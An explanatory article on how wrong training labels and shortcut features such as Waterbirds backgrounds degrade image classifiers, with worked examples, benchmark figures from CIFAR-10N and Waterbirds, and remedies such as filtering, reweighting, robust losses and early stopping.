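# Label noise and shortcut features in machine learning, and when cleaning the training data helps

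## What are label noise, shortcut features and data cleaning?

Label noise and shortcut features are two common faults in machine-learning training data. Label noise means that some training examples have the wrong answer, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". A shortcut feature is a cue that appears alongside the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, such as the grass in most photographs of cows. Either fault can make a system unreliable in use even when its test scores are respectable. Data cleaning means removing, correcting or reweighting training examples to limit the damage. Researchers have mostly studied the two faults separately. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers studying shortcuts have paid comparatively little attention to wrong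 labels, though a real dataset may well contain both.

### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable parameters, written θ. For each input, the network computes a probability for every class and predicts the most probable one. It learns its parameters from a training set of n inputs, with only each input's label as guidance. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that a network learning to tell two kinds of bird apart receives images and labels, but no explanation of what distinguishes the two kinds.

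The usual measure of how badly a network does on a training example is the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.90 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog". If the recorded label is "cat", the loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. If somebody has recorded "dog" by mistake, the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.91. The wrong label makes the loss about 37 times as large, even though the image and the network's output are the same.

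Standard training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss, with every example counting equally:

L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)]

Here ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i. This is called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same formula and then modifies the procedure. Examples with equal weights can still have very unequal influence. In a batch of ten cat photographs like the one above, nine labelled correctly and one labelled wrongly, the wrong label supplies about 80% of the total loss. Training lowers the loss by many small adjustments, and for cross-entropy the push on the score of the labelled class is proportional to 1 − p. This is 0.10 for a correct label in the example and 0.98 for the wrong one. A large network can eventually bring the loss close to zero even on wrong labels by memorising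 them, which means fitting each label without learning a pattern that carries over to new images.

### Kinds of label noise

The noise rate is the share of training labels that are wrong. It leaves out a good deal, because two datasets with the same noise rate can differ in which classes people or programs confuse. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, describe the pattern with a table of flip probabilities, known as a noise transition matrix. Its entries are

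Tᵢⱼ(x) = probability that the recorded label is j, given that the correct label is i and the input is x.

Symmetric noise is the simplest case. With K classes and a noise rate of ε, each label stays correct with probability 1 − ε and changes to each of the other classes with probability ε/(K − 1). With ten classes and 20% noise, the probability of changing to any particular wrong class is about 2.2%. In class-dependent noise, these probabilities can differ between classes, so trucks can be mislabeled as automobiles more often than as frogs. The invented figures below show both kinds of noise for three classes of equal size, with a noise rate of 20% in each case.

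| Noise | Correct class | Recorded as automobile | Recorded as truck | Recorded as frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Automobile | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Symmetric | Truck | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Symmetric | Frog | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Class-dependent | Automobile | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Class-dependent | Truck | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Class-dependent | Frog | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Both parts of the table assume that images of the same class are equally likely to be mislabeled, so a blurred truck has the same risk as a sharp one. With input-dependent noise, the flip probabilities can vary with the input x. Researchers have simulated this in several ways, for instance by giving more wrong labels to images near the boundary between two classes. Jo and colleagues study a version in which only chosen subgroups of the data contain wrong labels.

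Simulated noise is convenient because the experimenter knows exactly which labels are wrong. Whether it resembles the mistakes that people make is another matter, and CIFAR-10N exists largely to settle it. CIFAR-10, on which much of the research on label noise rests, consists of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. For CIFAR-10N, Wei and colleagues had workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk label the training images again, three workers to an image, at a base rate of three cents for ten images. They published several sets of the resulting labels:

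- One worker's label for each image has a noise rate of 17 to 18%.
- A majority vote among the three workers brings the noise rate down to 9.03%.
- The "worst" set takes a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, which raises the noise rate to 40.21%.

The "worst" figure is therefore the share of images that at least one of three workers mislabeled, not the error rate of any one worker. All three were right on 59.79% of the images, and all three agreed on 60.27%, so they agreed on a wrong label for only about 0.5%, or some 240 images.

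Human annotators confused trucks and automobiles at rates of roughly 25 to 30%, far above other pairs of classes, and when they mislabeled an animal, they usually chose another animal. To test whether errors also depended on the image, Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five clusters of similar appearance (as a trained network represents them) and estimated the flip probabilities within each cluster. If the noise depended only on the class, the five sets of probabilities should be nearly identical. They were in simulated noise, but they differed clearly in the human labels, with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶. The exact figure deserves little weight because the ten repetitions behind it reuse the same images, but the result is still strong evidence that human noise depends on the input.

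It is also not always clear what counts as a wrong label. In CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with a hundred classes, several pictures show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but many workers chose "man", and their answer counts as an error in the benchmark. Definitions of label noise rely on each image having one correct label, which is reasonable for CIFAR-10 but less reasonable as the number of classes grows.

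### Shortcut features, core features and groups

A wrong label is a fault in a single example, whereas a shortcut is a fault in how examples are distributed and can exist even when every label is correct. The standard illustration is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) assembled from existing photographs in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut each bird out of its picture and pasted it onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

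The shape and plumage of the bird are core features, meaning properties of the input that determine the correct label. The background is the shortcut feature. Steinmann and colleagues stress that these roles depend on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the core feature and the bird the shortcut. They also distinguish shortcuts that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water, from those that arise in collecting the data, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the photographs of waterbirds. Other authors use the terms spurious correlations, confounders or "Clever Hans" behaviour, the last named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's posture. Networks often learn shortcuts because of simplicity bias, a tendency to learn easy features first and rely on them.

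Definitions of a shortcut feature differ slightly. In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) mean a cue that appears with more than one class, such as a water background that sometimes has a landbird in front of it. Steinmann and colleagues also include cues that match the label perfectly in the training data. This broader definition is better for understanding the fault, but most cleaning methods address the narrower case, because when the match is perfect, the training set has no example that contradicts the shortcut.

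Combining the two labels with the two backgrounds gives four groups. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are shortcut-aligned because the background points to the correct label. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are shortcut-conflicting because only the bird itself points to the correct label. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple test for less obvious cases, which divides a cue's frequency within a class by its frequency in the whole dataset. The combination is aligned if the ratio is above one and conflicting if it is below one. The ratio is about 3.7 for waterbirds on water and about 0.07 for waterbirds on land.

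Groups matter because average accuracy can hide differences between them. For example, a classifier that relies mostly on the background might be tested on 1,000 hypothetical images in the style of Waterbirds, 500 of each class.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (aligned) | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Landbirds on water (conflicting) | 25 | 15 | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds on land (conflicting) | 25 | 10 | 40.0% |
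| Waterbirds on water (aligned) | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| All images | 1,000 | 965 | 96.5% |

The average accuracy is 96.5%, but the worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups, is 40%. A classifier that used only the background would still average 95%, with a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Real results look much the same. Sagawa and colleagues applied standard training to Waterbirds and measured an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The real training set has 4,795 images, and Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, gives the size of each group along with test results from a single training run:

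| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 77.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 57.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 93.6% |

Kumar reports an overall accuracy of 85.8% for this run, compared with 97.3%, mostly because the two averages are weighted differently. The Waterbirds test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so images whose background conflicts with their label are much more common in it than in training. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, and the same weighting would raise Kumar's average to about 97.0%. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the weighting, which is one reason to prefer it when comparing papers.

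CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, contains a shortcut that nobody added deliberately. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (0.85%) show blond men, and standard training reaches 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group. Text datasets have shortcuts too. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" and "nothing" are a shortcut to "contradiction".

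Coloured MNIST contains both label noise and a shortcut feature by design. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced it as a variant of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but 25% of the labels are first flipped at random, so a classifier that reads the shapes perfectly agrees with the recorded labels only 75% of the time. Each digit is then coloured red or green to match its recorded label in 80% of cases in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. Colour alone therefore predicts about 85% of the training labels, more than shape does. In the test data, colour matches the label only 10% of the time. A classifier trained in the standard way scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, well below guessing. Because colour follows the recorded label even when that label is wrong, a network that relies on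 colour also fits most of the wrong labels.

A dataset can have both label noise and a shortcut feature. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that Waterbirds, the standard example of a dataset with a shortcut, also contained wrong labels. Some landbirds were labeled as waterbirds because of similarities between species names.

### Filtering, relabelling and reweighting

All three forms of data cleaning act on the training examples and leave the network's design alone. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, give a formula that covers two of them:

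L(θ, w) = (1/n) × [w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ)]

Each example has a weight wᵢ of zero or more. Setting every weight to 1 gives standard training. Filtering deletes some examples by setting their weights to 0 and leaves the others at 1. The examples to delete are usually chosen by a suspicion score, a number for each example such as its loss under a trial model. Reweighting allows any weight of zero or more, including weights above 1, and is often used against a shortcut to make rare examples count more. For instance, weighting each Waterbirds image by one over the size of its group makes a single waterbird on land count as much as 62 landbirds on land.

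Relabelling keeps the example and changes its target. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, describe the common recipe as a mixture:

new target = λ × recorded label + (1 − λ) × the model's own guess

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the recorded label gets. For the cat recorded as "dog", with λ at 0.2 and "cat" as the model's guess, the loss falls from 3.91 to about 0.87, and training now pushes the model mostly towards the correct class. Relabelling keeps images that filtering would discard. Its weakness is that the guess comes from a model trained on the same faulty labels. In one experiment by Fan and Li with human labels for CIFAR-100, among the images whose recorded labels scored as most trustworthy, the model's guess matched the recorded label 99.7% of the time but was correct only 74.7% of the time.

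Each of these methods needs some way to tell which examples deserve less trust and which deserve more attention, and this is harder when a dataset has both label noise and a shortcut. Suppose a network relies on backgrounds and gives any bird in a forest a probability of 0.95 for "landbird" and 0.05 for "waterbird". A mallard pasted onto a forest and correctly labelled "waterbird" has a loss of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. A sparrow in the same forest, wrongly labelled "waterbird", has the same loss. The mallard is among the most useful images in the training set because it contradicts the shortcut, while the mislabelled sparrow only does harm. A rule that deletes high-loss examples removes both images, and a rule that gives high-loss examples more weight, which is how Jo and colleagues describe many remedies for shortcuts, gives more weight to both.

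## How do wrong labels damage a trained network?

Random labelling errors don't necessarily change what a network should learn. If every wrong class is equally likely, the correct class can still be the most common label for images of a given kind, even when well over half of all labels are wrong. Networks trained on such data still lose much of their accuracy, because they first learn the patterns that images of a class share and then memorise individual wrong labels.

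### Why symmetric noise can be harmless in principle

Let pₖ be the probability that the correct label of an image is k, given what the image looks like. For a clear photograph, one class has probability 1. For a blurred one, it might be 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog". With K classes and symmetric noise at a rate of ε, the recorded label can be k in two ways. Either the correct label is k and survives, with probability (1 − ε)pₖ, or the correct label is another class and the noise changes it to k, with probability (1 − pₖ) × ε/(K − 1). Adding the two gives the probability qₖ of seeing k as the recorded label:

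qₖ = ε/(K − 1) + (1 − εK/(K − 1)) × pₖ

The noise adds the same constant to every class's probability and shrinks all differences between classes by the same factor. The class with the highest p also has the highest q as long as that factor is positive, which means ε is below (K − 1)/K, or 90% with ten classes.

At a noise rate of 40% with ten classes, the constant is 0.044 and the factor is 0.556. A clear photograph of a cat has a 60% chance of being labeled "cat" and a 4.4% chance of getting each other label. For the blurred photograph, "cat" falls to 35.0% and "dog" to 29.4%. "Cat" is still the most likely label, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 5.6, and detecting the smaller lead with the same confidence takes about twice as many examples.

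*Label Noise* (2024) uses the term "immunity" when the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the noisy labels also makes the fewest on the correct ones. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that networks reach the lowest possible error at any noise rate below the threshold if their estimates of the label probabilities become exact as the training set grows.

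Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled digit in MNIST and still obtained a test accuracy above 90%. If the random labels fall evenly on all ten digits, about 89% of the labels are wrong, and the correct digit has 10.9% of the labels, only slightly more than the 9.9% for each wrong digit. However, they kept plenty of correct examples and found that heavier noise requires a larger dataset. Their result therefore does not mean that a network trained on a fixed set of 50,000 images would still be accurate if most of the labels were wrong.

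### When the pattern of errors matters

Class-dependent noise can change which label is most likely at much lower rates. Suppose annotators label 40% of trucks as automobiles but never make the opposite mistake. A clear truck still has a 60% chance of being labeled "truck". But an ambiguous vehicle with a 70% chance of being a truck and a 30% chance of being an automobile has only a 42% chance of being labeled "truck" and a 58% chance of being labeled "automobile". A classifier that learned the recorded labels perfectly would therefore answer "automobile" for every image with between a 50% and 83% chance of showing a truck.

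For two classes with noise rates α and β, Priebe and colleagues give an older result by which the lowest achievable error grows by a factor of

1 + 2|α − β| / (1 − 2 × max(α, β))

With noise rates of 40% and 0%, the classifier's error can be up to 5 times the lowest achievable error. In this worst case, every image sits just below the 83% boundary, so the better answer is wrong 17% of the time and the classifier's answer is wrong 83% of the time. If all images are clear, the lowest achievable error is zero with or without the noise, and class-dependent noise does harm in principle only when some wrong label becomes more common than the correct one. When all the errors in a class go to a single other class, that happens at 50% noise instead of 90%.

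Input-dependent noise can damage a network even when few labels are wrong overall. If annotators label every pickup truck as an automobile, the training set contains no evidence that pickups are trucks, however accurate the other labels are. A small real example is CIFAR-10N, where all three workers gave the same wrong label to roughly 240 images.

### Early learning and memorisation

In 2017, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on images with random labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025) recounts that the networks could memorise the entire dataset. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. A low training loss is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything useful, or that its labels are right.

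Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues qualified this finding in the same year by showing that their networks learned simple patterns from the correctly labelled examples first and fitted the contradictory labels later. Much of the later work on noisy labels relies on this order, including the practice of treating examples whose loss stays small as correctly labelled.

Some arithmetic helps to explain the order. In a set of 1,000 similar photographs of cats with 40% symmetric noise, 600 have the label "cat" and about 44 have each of the nine other labels. At the start, the network gives every class a probability of 0.1. Each correct label pushes the score for "cat" up with a strength of 0.9, and each wrong label pushes it down with a strength of 0.1. The totals are 540 up and 40 down, so the network quickly learns to answer "cat".

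Features that all 1,000 photographs share can raise the probability of "cat" only to 0.6. At that point, the 600 correct labels push it up with a strength of 0.4 each and the 400 wrong ones push it down with a strength of 0.6 each, so both sides total 240 and cancel. To reduce the average loss below its value there, about 1.55, the network has to learn details that distinguish individual photographs, such as an unusual patch of background. A large network has enough parameters to do this for thousands of images.

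*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) followed both phases in multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers. After five epochs (passes through the training set), the networks predicted the correct label for 96% of the mislabelled training examples at 20% noise and 83% at 80% noise. They had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23, while test accuracy fell. After 200 epochs, the networks had memorised 96 to 98% of the wrong labels.

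Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning modular arithmetic fitted the wrong labels slightly earlier under several training algorithms, as did a three-layer network on MNIST. These networks used full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set, whereas image classifiers normally learn from small random batches. The proposed explanation is that a wrongly labeled example can change the network more than a correctly labeled one from the start of training. Early learning of correct labels is common in image classification, but anyone using a method that depends on it should check that it occurs.

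### How much accuracy networks lose on CIFAR-10

Memorising wrong labels substantially lowers a network's test accuracy. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *ε-Softmax*, trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy for 120 epochs and measured its accuracy after the last one. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, also used an eight-layer network. Their scores for the same synthetic noise are within two points of those in *ε-Softmax*, so it is reasonable to treat Hu and Ma's as last-epoch scores too. The test labels are correct in both papers.

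| Noise in the training labels | Share of all labels wrong | Test accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Symmetric | 20% | 75.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Symmetric | 40% | 58.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Symmetric | 60% | 39.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| Symmetric | 80% | 19.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Class-dependent, 20% in five classes | 10% | 83.8% | Wang and colleagues |
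| Class-dependent, 40% in five classes | 20% | 75.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| Input-dependent | 20% | 74.8% | Hu and Ma |
| Input-dependent | 40% | 57.9% | Hu and Ma |

The usual recipe for the class-dependent rows relabels some trucks as automobiles, some birds as airplanes and some deer as horses, and swaps some cat and dog labels. What papers call "40% asymmetric noise" changes 40% of the labels in these five classes and none in the other five, so only 20% of all labels are wrong.

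When the noise rates are on the same scale, the pattern of the errors makes little difference to final accuracy. With 20% of labels wrong, accuracy is about 75% for all three kinds of noise. Under symmetric noise, accuracy stays close to the share of training labels that are correct. It is 58.5% when 60% are correct and 39.2% when 40% are. A network would get roughly the same results if it gave each test image the recorded label of one similar training image.

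The formula for symmetric noise implies that far better results are possible, since at 40% noise the correct label of a clear image is still more than thirteen times as common as any other. The theorem by Priebe and colleagues is consistent with the table because it applies to ever larger training sets and networks that estimate the label probabilities well, and a network that has memorised 50,000 labels estimates them badly. The networks that Priebe and colleagues trained did much better on CIFAR-10, with accuracy falling only slowly until the noise approached 90%, so the details of training evidently matter a great deal.

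Human labelling errors have a similar effect. For CIFAR-10N, the relabelled version of CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues list scores for ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, from the epoch with the best test accuracy out of 100. Hu and Ma's scores are for the smaller network.

| CIFAR-10N label set | Labels wrong | ResNet-34, best epoch | Eight-layer network, final score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
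| Majority vote | 9.0% | 87.8% | 85.1% | 2.6 points |
| One worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 78.8% | 6.2 points |
| "Worst" | 40.2% | 77.7% | 61.8% | 15.9 points |

The last column is only a rough guide to how much accuracy is lost to memorisation, because the best-epoch and last-epoch scores come from networks with different architectures. A better architecture could easily account for a difference of 2.6 points. It is much less likely to explain why the difference grows sixfold with the noise rate, so most of the 15.9 points probably reflects memorisation. The best-epoch scores are also somewhat too high as a guide to practice, because choosing an epoch by its test accuracy requires correct labels that a practitioner may not have.

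Published baselines for standard training on the same labels can therefore differ widely. Fan and Li give a third figure for the "worst" set, 67.7%. A new method that reaches 78% would seem a large improvement over a baseline of 61.8% but almost none over one of 77.7%.

### Which layers change most

Wrong labels affect some parts of a network more than others. Fan and Li computed the gradient, the direction in which training would move the parameters, twice on the same batch of images, once with the correct labels and once with the noisy labels. They divided the size of the difference between the two gradients by the size of the gradient for correct labels. In ResNet-18, which has four successive blocks of layers, raising the symmetric noise rate from 20% to 80% had the following effect.

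| Block of ResNet-18 | Relative change in gradient at 20% noise | At 80% noise |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.57 | 2.05 |
| Last | 1.83 | 3.83 |

Label noise of 20% redirects all the blocks about equally. At 80%, it redirects the last block almost twice as strongly as the first. Two other architectures showed the same trend.

Fan and Li also checked whether the network's internal representation of each mislabelled image was closer to the average for its recorded class than to the average for its correct class. At 50% noise, this was true of 29.0% of mislabelled images in the first block and 99.7% in the last. The last-block figure mostly reflects memorisation, because a network that outputs the wrong label has to place the image with the wrong class somewhere before the output. The low first-block figure is more informative because it suggests that the early layers continue to represent general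 visual features while the later ones learn most of the label errors.

The features still become less useful overall. Fan and Li froze each block and trained a simple linear classifier on its output. Average accuracy over the four blocks fell from 72.4% at 20% noise to 60.0% at 80%. This is a problem for relabelling because the model's guesses come from the layers that the noise has changed most.

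### Confidence and adversarial vulnerability

Label noise should also affect calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Whether the network becomes underconfident or overconfident depends on how long training continues. With 40% symmetric noise, a network that had learned the recorded labels' probabilities exactly would be only 60% confident that a clear image of a cat shows a cat, despite being right about such images almost every time. A network that has memorised its training set assigns nearly 100% probability to each recorded label. If it is similarly confident on new images but right on only 58% of them, it is badly overconfident.

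Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, prove that their training objective avoids underconfidence. Under suitable assumptions, including a noise rate that is the same for every image, the objective's best solution gives full confidence to the correct label. They note that standard training lacks this property. The proof concerns an ideal solution, so it is weak evidence of how well calibrated a real network would be.

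Wrong labels plausibly make a network more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to its input. A network that memorises a wrong label makes wrong predictions in a region around that training image, and a correctly classified image nearby may need only a small change to end up inside it. Accuracy scores don't measure how much this matters on CIFAR-10. Wrong labels cause a clearer problem for the usual defence, which trains a network on worst-case changes. Birrell and Ebrahimi note that worst-case objectives concentrate on the examples with the largest loss, which is counterproductive when many of those examples have wrong labels.

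### Robust losses

Robust losses reduce the damage without changing the data. They replace cross-entropy with a function that gives less influence to labels the network finds implausible. The theory starts from a simple condition: for any output of the network, the losses for all K possible labels must add up to the same constant C. Under symmetric noise, the expected loss on an image with correct label y is then

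(1 − ε) × L(y) + ε/(K − 1) × (C − L(y)) = (1 − εK/(K − 1)) × L(y) + constant

The factor multiplying L(y) is the same as in the formula for the recorded labels. For ten classes, it is positive below the 90% threshold, so minimising the noisy loss also minimises the loss on correct labels. Mean absolute error, which equals 2(1 − p) for a classifier, satisfies the condition, but cross-entropy does not.

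Mean absolute error is very hard to train with. Its gradient for the labelled class is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. This is close to zero when the network has not yet learned anything about an image. On CIFAR-100, even with every label correct, Wang and colleagues obtained only 5.3% accuracy with mean absolute error, compared with 70.8% with cross-entropy.

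Generalised cross-entropy, or GCE, is a compromise between the two:

L = (1 − p^q) / q

As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy −ln p. At q = 1, it is 1 − p, or half the mean absolute error. The push on the labelled class is proportional to p^q × (1 − p), so GCE multiplies the push of cross-entropy by p^q. In the earlier example of the cat photograph, with 0.90 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog", the common setting of q = 0.7 reduces the push of the wrong label "dog" from 0.98 to 0.063, but that of the correct label only from 0.10 to 0.093. GCE also reduces the push of a correct label to which the network gives a low probability, such as that of a waterbird photographed in a forest.

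The final scores for the eight-layer network show how much this helps:

| Noise in the training labels | Share of all labels wrong | Cross-entropy | GCE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.5% | 89.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| Symmetric | 40% | 58.5% | 82.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| Symmetric | 80% | 19.0% | 25.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| Class-dependent, 40% in five classes | 20% | 75.3% | 74.0% | Wang and colleagues |
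| Input-dependent | 40% | 57.9% | 79.9% | Hu and Ma |
| CIFAR-10N, "worst" | 40.2% | 61.8% | 75.3% | Hu and Ma |

GCE recovers 24 points under 40% symmetric noise but none under class-dependent noise, even though class-dependent noise makes only half as many labels wrong. This difference follows from the formula. When 40% of cats are labelled "dog", the network learns to give "dog" a probability of about 0.4 for cats in general, and the wrong label keeps about three quarters as much of its influence on training as the correct label does. When the errors are spread evenly over nine classes, each wrong label has a probability of about 0.044 and keeps only about a sixth as much. The pattern of errors has little effect on how much accuracy a memorising network loses, but a large effect on how much of it GCE can recover.

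Newer losses do better on the difficult case. Birrell and Ebrahimi's method, ANTIDOTE, weights each example in a batch by exp(−loss/λ) and adjusts λ during training. With cross-entropy, this weight equals p^(1/λ) before normalisation, so it closely resembles the factor p^q in GCE. In their tests with the same settings as Wang and colleagues, ANTIDOTE reached 87.7% under 40% symmetric noise, only about three points below standard training on correct labels, and 84.6% under the class-dependent noise in the table. Any method that removes wrong labels should therefore have to beat a good robust loss as well as standard training, which is a much weaker baseline.

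Robust losses also have drawbacks. The best setting depends on the data. On CIFAR-100 with correct labels, Wang and colleagues found that GCE reached 70.6% at q = 0.5 but only 18.3% at q = 0.9. GCE's advantage over cross-entropy also shrinks when both losses can stop at their best epoch. On the "worst" labels, GCE leads by 13.5 points in Hu and Ma's final scores but by only 3.0 points in the best-epoch scores for ResNet-34. Much of GCE's effect is to prevent late memorisation, which stopping earlier can often do too.

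### Early stopping

Early stopping means ending training, or returning to a saved copy of the network, at the epoch with the highest accuracy on held-out validation examples. This still works when the validation labels have symmetric noise. The expected accuracy on noisy labels follows the same formula as the label probabilities, so at 40% noise a true accuracy of 80% appears as 48.9%, and 70% appears as 43.3%. These figures are misleading, but they are in the right order, which is enough to choose an epoch. Under class-dependent or input-dependent noise, the order may be wrong, because a network can raise its validation score by learning the annotators' habitual mistakes.

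Priebe and colleagues discuss a 2020 proof that early stopping protects a network with one hidden layer from wrong labels, but the proof only covers noise rates up to 1/(4(K − 1)), where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, that limit is 2.8%, far below the noise rates at which people use early stopping.

Recent experiments suggest that large networks may not need early stopping when some labels are wrong. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to distinguish 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs in CIFAR-10, and added 1,400 automobiles labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Their architectures had roughly 1, 10 and 100 parameters per training image. In small or shallow networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually fell as the networks memorised the automobiles. In the larger, deeper ones, accuracy peaked after they had fitted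 every random label, and hardly declined afterwards. The result held with cross-entropy and data augmentation, and when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of automobiles.

To see how this could happen, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed a simpler, exactly solvable model. One part of the model learns a rule shared by all examples, and another part can fit examples individually. If the second part is strong enough relative to the first, the model can fit random labels without distorting the learned rule. Otherwise, fitting them eventually makes the learned rule worse. They do not claim to have shown that deep networks work this way.

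Even when accuracy does not fall late in training, as they found, wrong labels may have kept it lower throughout than it would have been with correct labels. The pattern is also not reliable across datasets. Hu and Ma trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, and in several noise settings its accuracy declined late in training even with GCE. A deep network may not need early stopping, but the only safe way to find out is to track its validation accuracy.

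## Why do networks rely on shortcuts, and do wrong labels make it worse?

Networks rely on shortcuts because an easy cue that fits most of the training data lowers the loss sooner than a harder cue that fits all of it. After learning the easy cue, a large network can memorise the few examples that contradict it, just as it memorises wrong labels. Wrong labels can make the problem worse. In theory and in synthetic experiments, even random errors bias training towards the shortcut, although the shortcut becomes the better predictor only if most labels are wrong among the examples where it and the core feature disagree. The evidence from realistic images is weaker.

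### How the easy feature gets ahead

In a training set of 1,000 images in the style of Waterbirds, the background points to the correct label in 950 images and the wrong one in 50. An untrained network gives each class a probability of 0.5, so each image pushes the score of its label up with a strength of 0.5. All 1,000 images push the network towards using the bird, for a total of 500. Of these, 950 also push it towards using the background and 50 push against, for a net total of 450. The background therefore starts with 90% as much support as the bird. If the network learns the colour and texture of a background slightly faster than the shape of a bill, its predictions will initially depend more on the background than on the bird.

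Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a version of this for a simplified network. They use these symbols:

- y is the correct label, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird.
- a is the shortcut, +1 for water and −1 for land. An image is shortcut-aligned if a = y and shortcut-conflicting if a = −y.
- α is the share of aligned images in the training set, here 0.95.
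- βᶜ and βˢ are the strengths of the core feature and the shortcut. They measure how far a training step on one image shifts the network's output on other images through that feature.

The theorem applies when

βˢ × (2α − 1) > βᶜ

The factor 2α − 1 is the aligned share minus the conflicting share, which is 90% in the example. The shortcut has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature when α is 0.95, but five times as strong when α is 0.6.

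The network's output h is positive when it favours "waterbird" and negative when it favours "landbird". The margin y × h is therefore positive when the network is right, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). Before training, the average output over random starting parameters is zero, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. That is the loss of a coin toss. The margins then begin to change at these rates:

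aligned images: ½ × [βᶜ + βˢ(2α − 1)]

conflicting images: ½ × [βᶜ − βˢ(2α − 1)]

The first rate is always positive, and the condition makes the second negative. For some period after training starts, the loss at the average margin is therefore below ln 2 for every aligned image and above ln 2 for every conflicting one. Giving both classes equal probability produces a loss of ln 2, so the network at first does worse than chance on a conflicting image, such as a waterbird in a forest.

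The proof covers very wide networks that behave almost like linear models, and it assumes that separate parts of the network handle the core feature and the shortcut. It doesn't give the length of the period. Fazla and Hashemi also analyze a version in which feature strengths vary between images. In that version, the loss on a conflicting image can fall from the first step if the bird is distinctive or the background is nondescript, so a low early loss doesn't prove that an image is aligned. To see whether a real network behaves similarly, they trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on Waterbirds and fed it the birds and the backgrounds of landbird-on-land images separately. Its output settled much faster for the backgrounds than for the birds.

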